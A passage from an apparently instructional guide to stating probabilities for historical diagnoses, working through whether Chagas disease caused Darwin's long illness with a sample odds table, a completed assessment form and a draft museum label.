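5. **What would change it.** Name the assumptions that matter most and the discoveries that would raise or lower the probability.
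6. **Whether anything obtainable could settle it.** Write "unchecked", "still testable" or "unverifiable", with the date.

The last item can separate claims that otherwise look alike. Distillations' *Diagnosing the Dead* (2022) discusses the theory that Abraham Lincoln had Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder that often makes people tall and long-limbed. His blood survives on objects from the night he was shot, so the theory can still be tested, but most diagnoses of the dead have no such evidence.

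### Did Darwin have Chagas disease?

Charles Darwin was ill for much of his adult life. He had boils, fainting fits, heart flutters, numb fingers, migraines and eczema, and he once vomited on 27 days in a row. Distillations lists nine diagnoses that modern writers have proposed: lupus, narcolepsy, middle-ear damage, an allergy to pigeons, agoraphobia, chronic fatigue syndrome, a tumour of the adrenal gland, hepatitis and Chagas disease. Others have suggested OCD and panic disorder.

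Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, spread by blood-sucking bugs in the Americas, that can damage the heart and gut years after the bite. In his account of the voyage of the *Beagle*, Darwin wrote that one of these bugs attacked him in Argentina in March 1835. But in his autobiography he recalled palpitations and pain around his heart in 1831, before he sailed.

Suppose an AI system writes, "Darwin suffered from Chagas disease, which he caught from an insect bite in Argentina." This states a cause as fact and mentions no other possible causes. "Darwin's symptoms were consistent with Chagas disease" is defensible but hardly more useful, because vomiting and heart flutters are consistent with many other illnesses.

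To fill in the form, the overseer must first make the claim more exact. Darwin may have had several illnesses at once, so the probabilities of each could add up to more than 100%. The claim "Chagas disease was the main cause of his long illness" avoids this, because only one illness can be the main cause. Two reviewers then estimate the odds separately. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
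|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, given the bug's attack | 1 to 20 | 1 to 8 |
| Years of vomiting and heart flutters | × 2 | × 3 |
| Heart trouble before the voyage | × 1/2 | × 2/3 |
| Posterior odds | 1 to 20 | 1 to 4 |
| Probability | 5% | 20% |

Both reviewers lower the odds for the early heart trouble, because it suggests that Darwin already had an illness that might explain some of his later symptoms. Most of their disagreement comes from the prior odds, so they could look for better evidence on how often a bite from such a bug leads to lasting disease. The completed form might look like this:

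| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and level | Chagas disease was the main cause of Darwin's long illness (a claim about cause) |
| Evidence and independence | Vomiting and later heart flutters: "consistent with". Heart trouble in 1831: "not consistent with" an infection caught in 1835. The bug's attack shows exposure, not infection. Darwin himself is the source for much of this |
| Rivals considered | The eight other diagnoses above, OCD, panic disorder, a combination of illnesses, and something nobody has proposed |
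| Probability | 5–20% that the claim is true, and 80–95% that it is false. Confidence in this range is low, because nobody tested him for the parasite |
| What would change it | A record of fever and swelling soon after the bite would raise the probability. A record of similar vomiting before 1835 would lower it |
| Could anything obtainable settle it? | Unverifiable as of December 2026. DNA from his remains might show infection, but not that the infection made him ill |

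The claim that Darwin carried the parasite needs to be judged separately from the claim that it caused his vomiting. The first might be testable if the parasite's DNA has survived and Westminster Abbey, where he is buried, allowed someone to look for it. Even a positive result would leave open whether the parasite caused the vomiting, just as Beethoven's hepatitis B infection leaves open whether the virus caused his death.

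Few museum visitors would want to read the whole form. If the reviewers' figures were real, the label could say: "Darwin was ill for much of his adult life and often vomited. The cause is unknown. Chagas disease is one of many suggestions, but it is very unlikely (a 5–20% chance) to have been the main cause."
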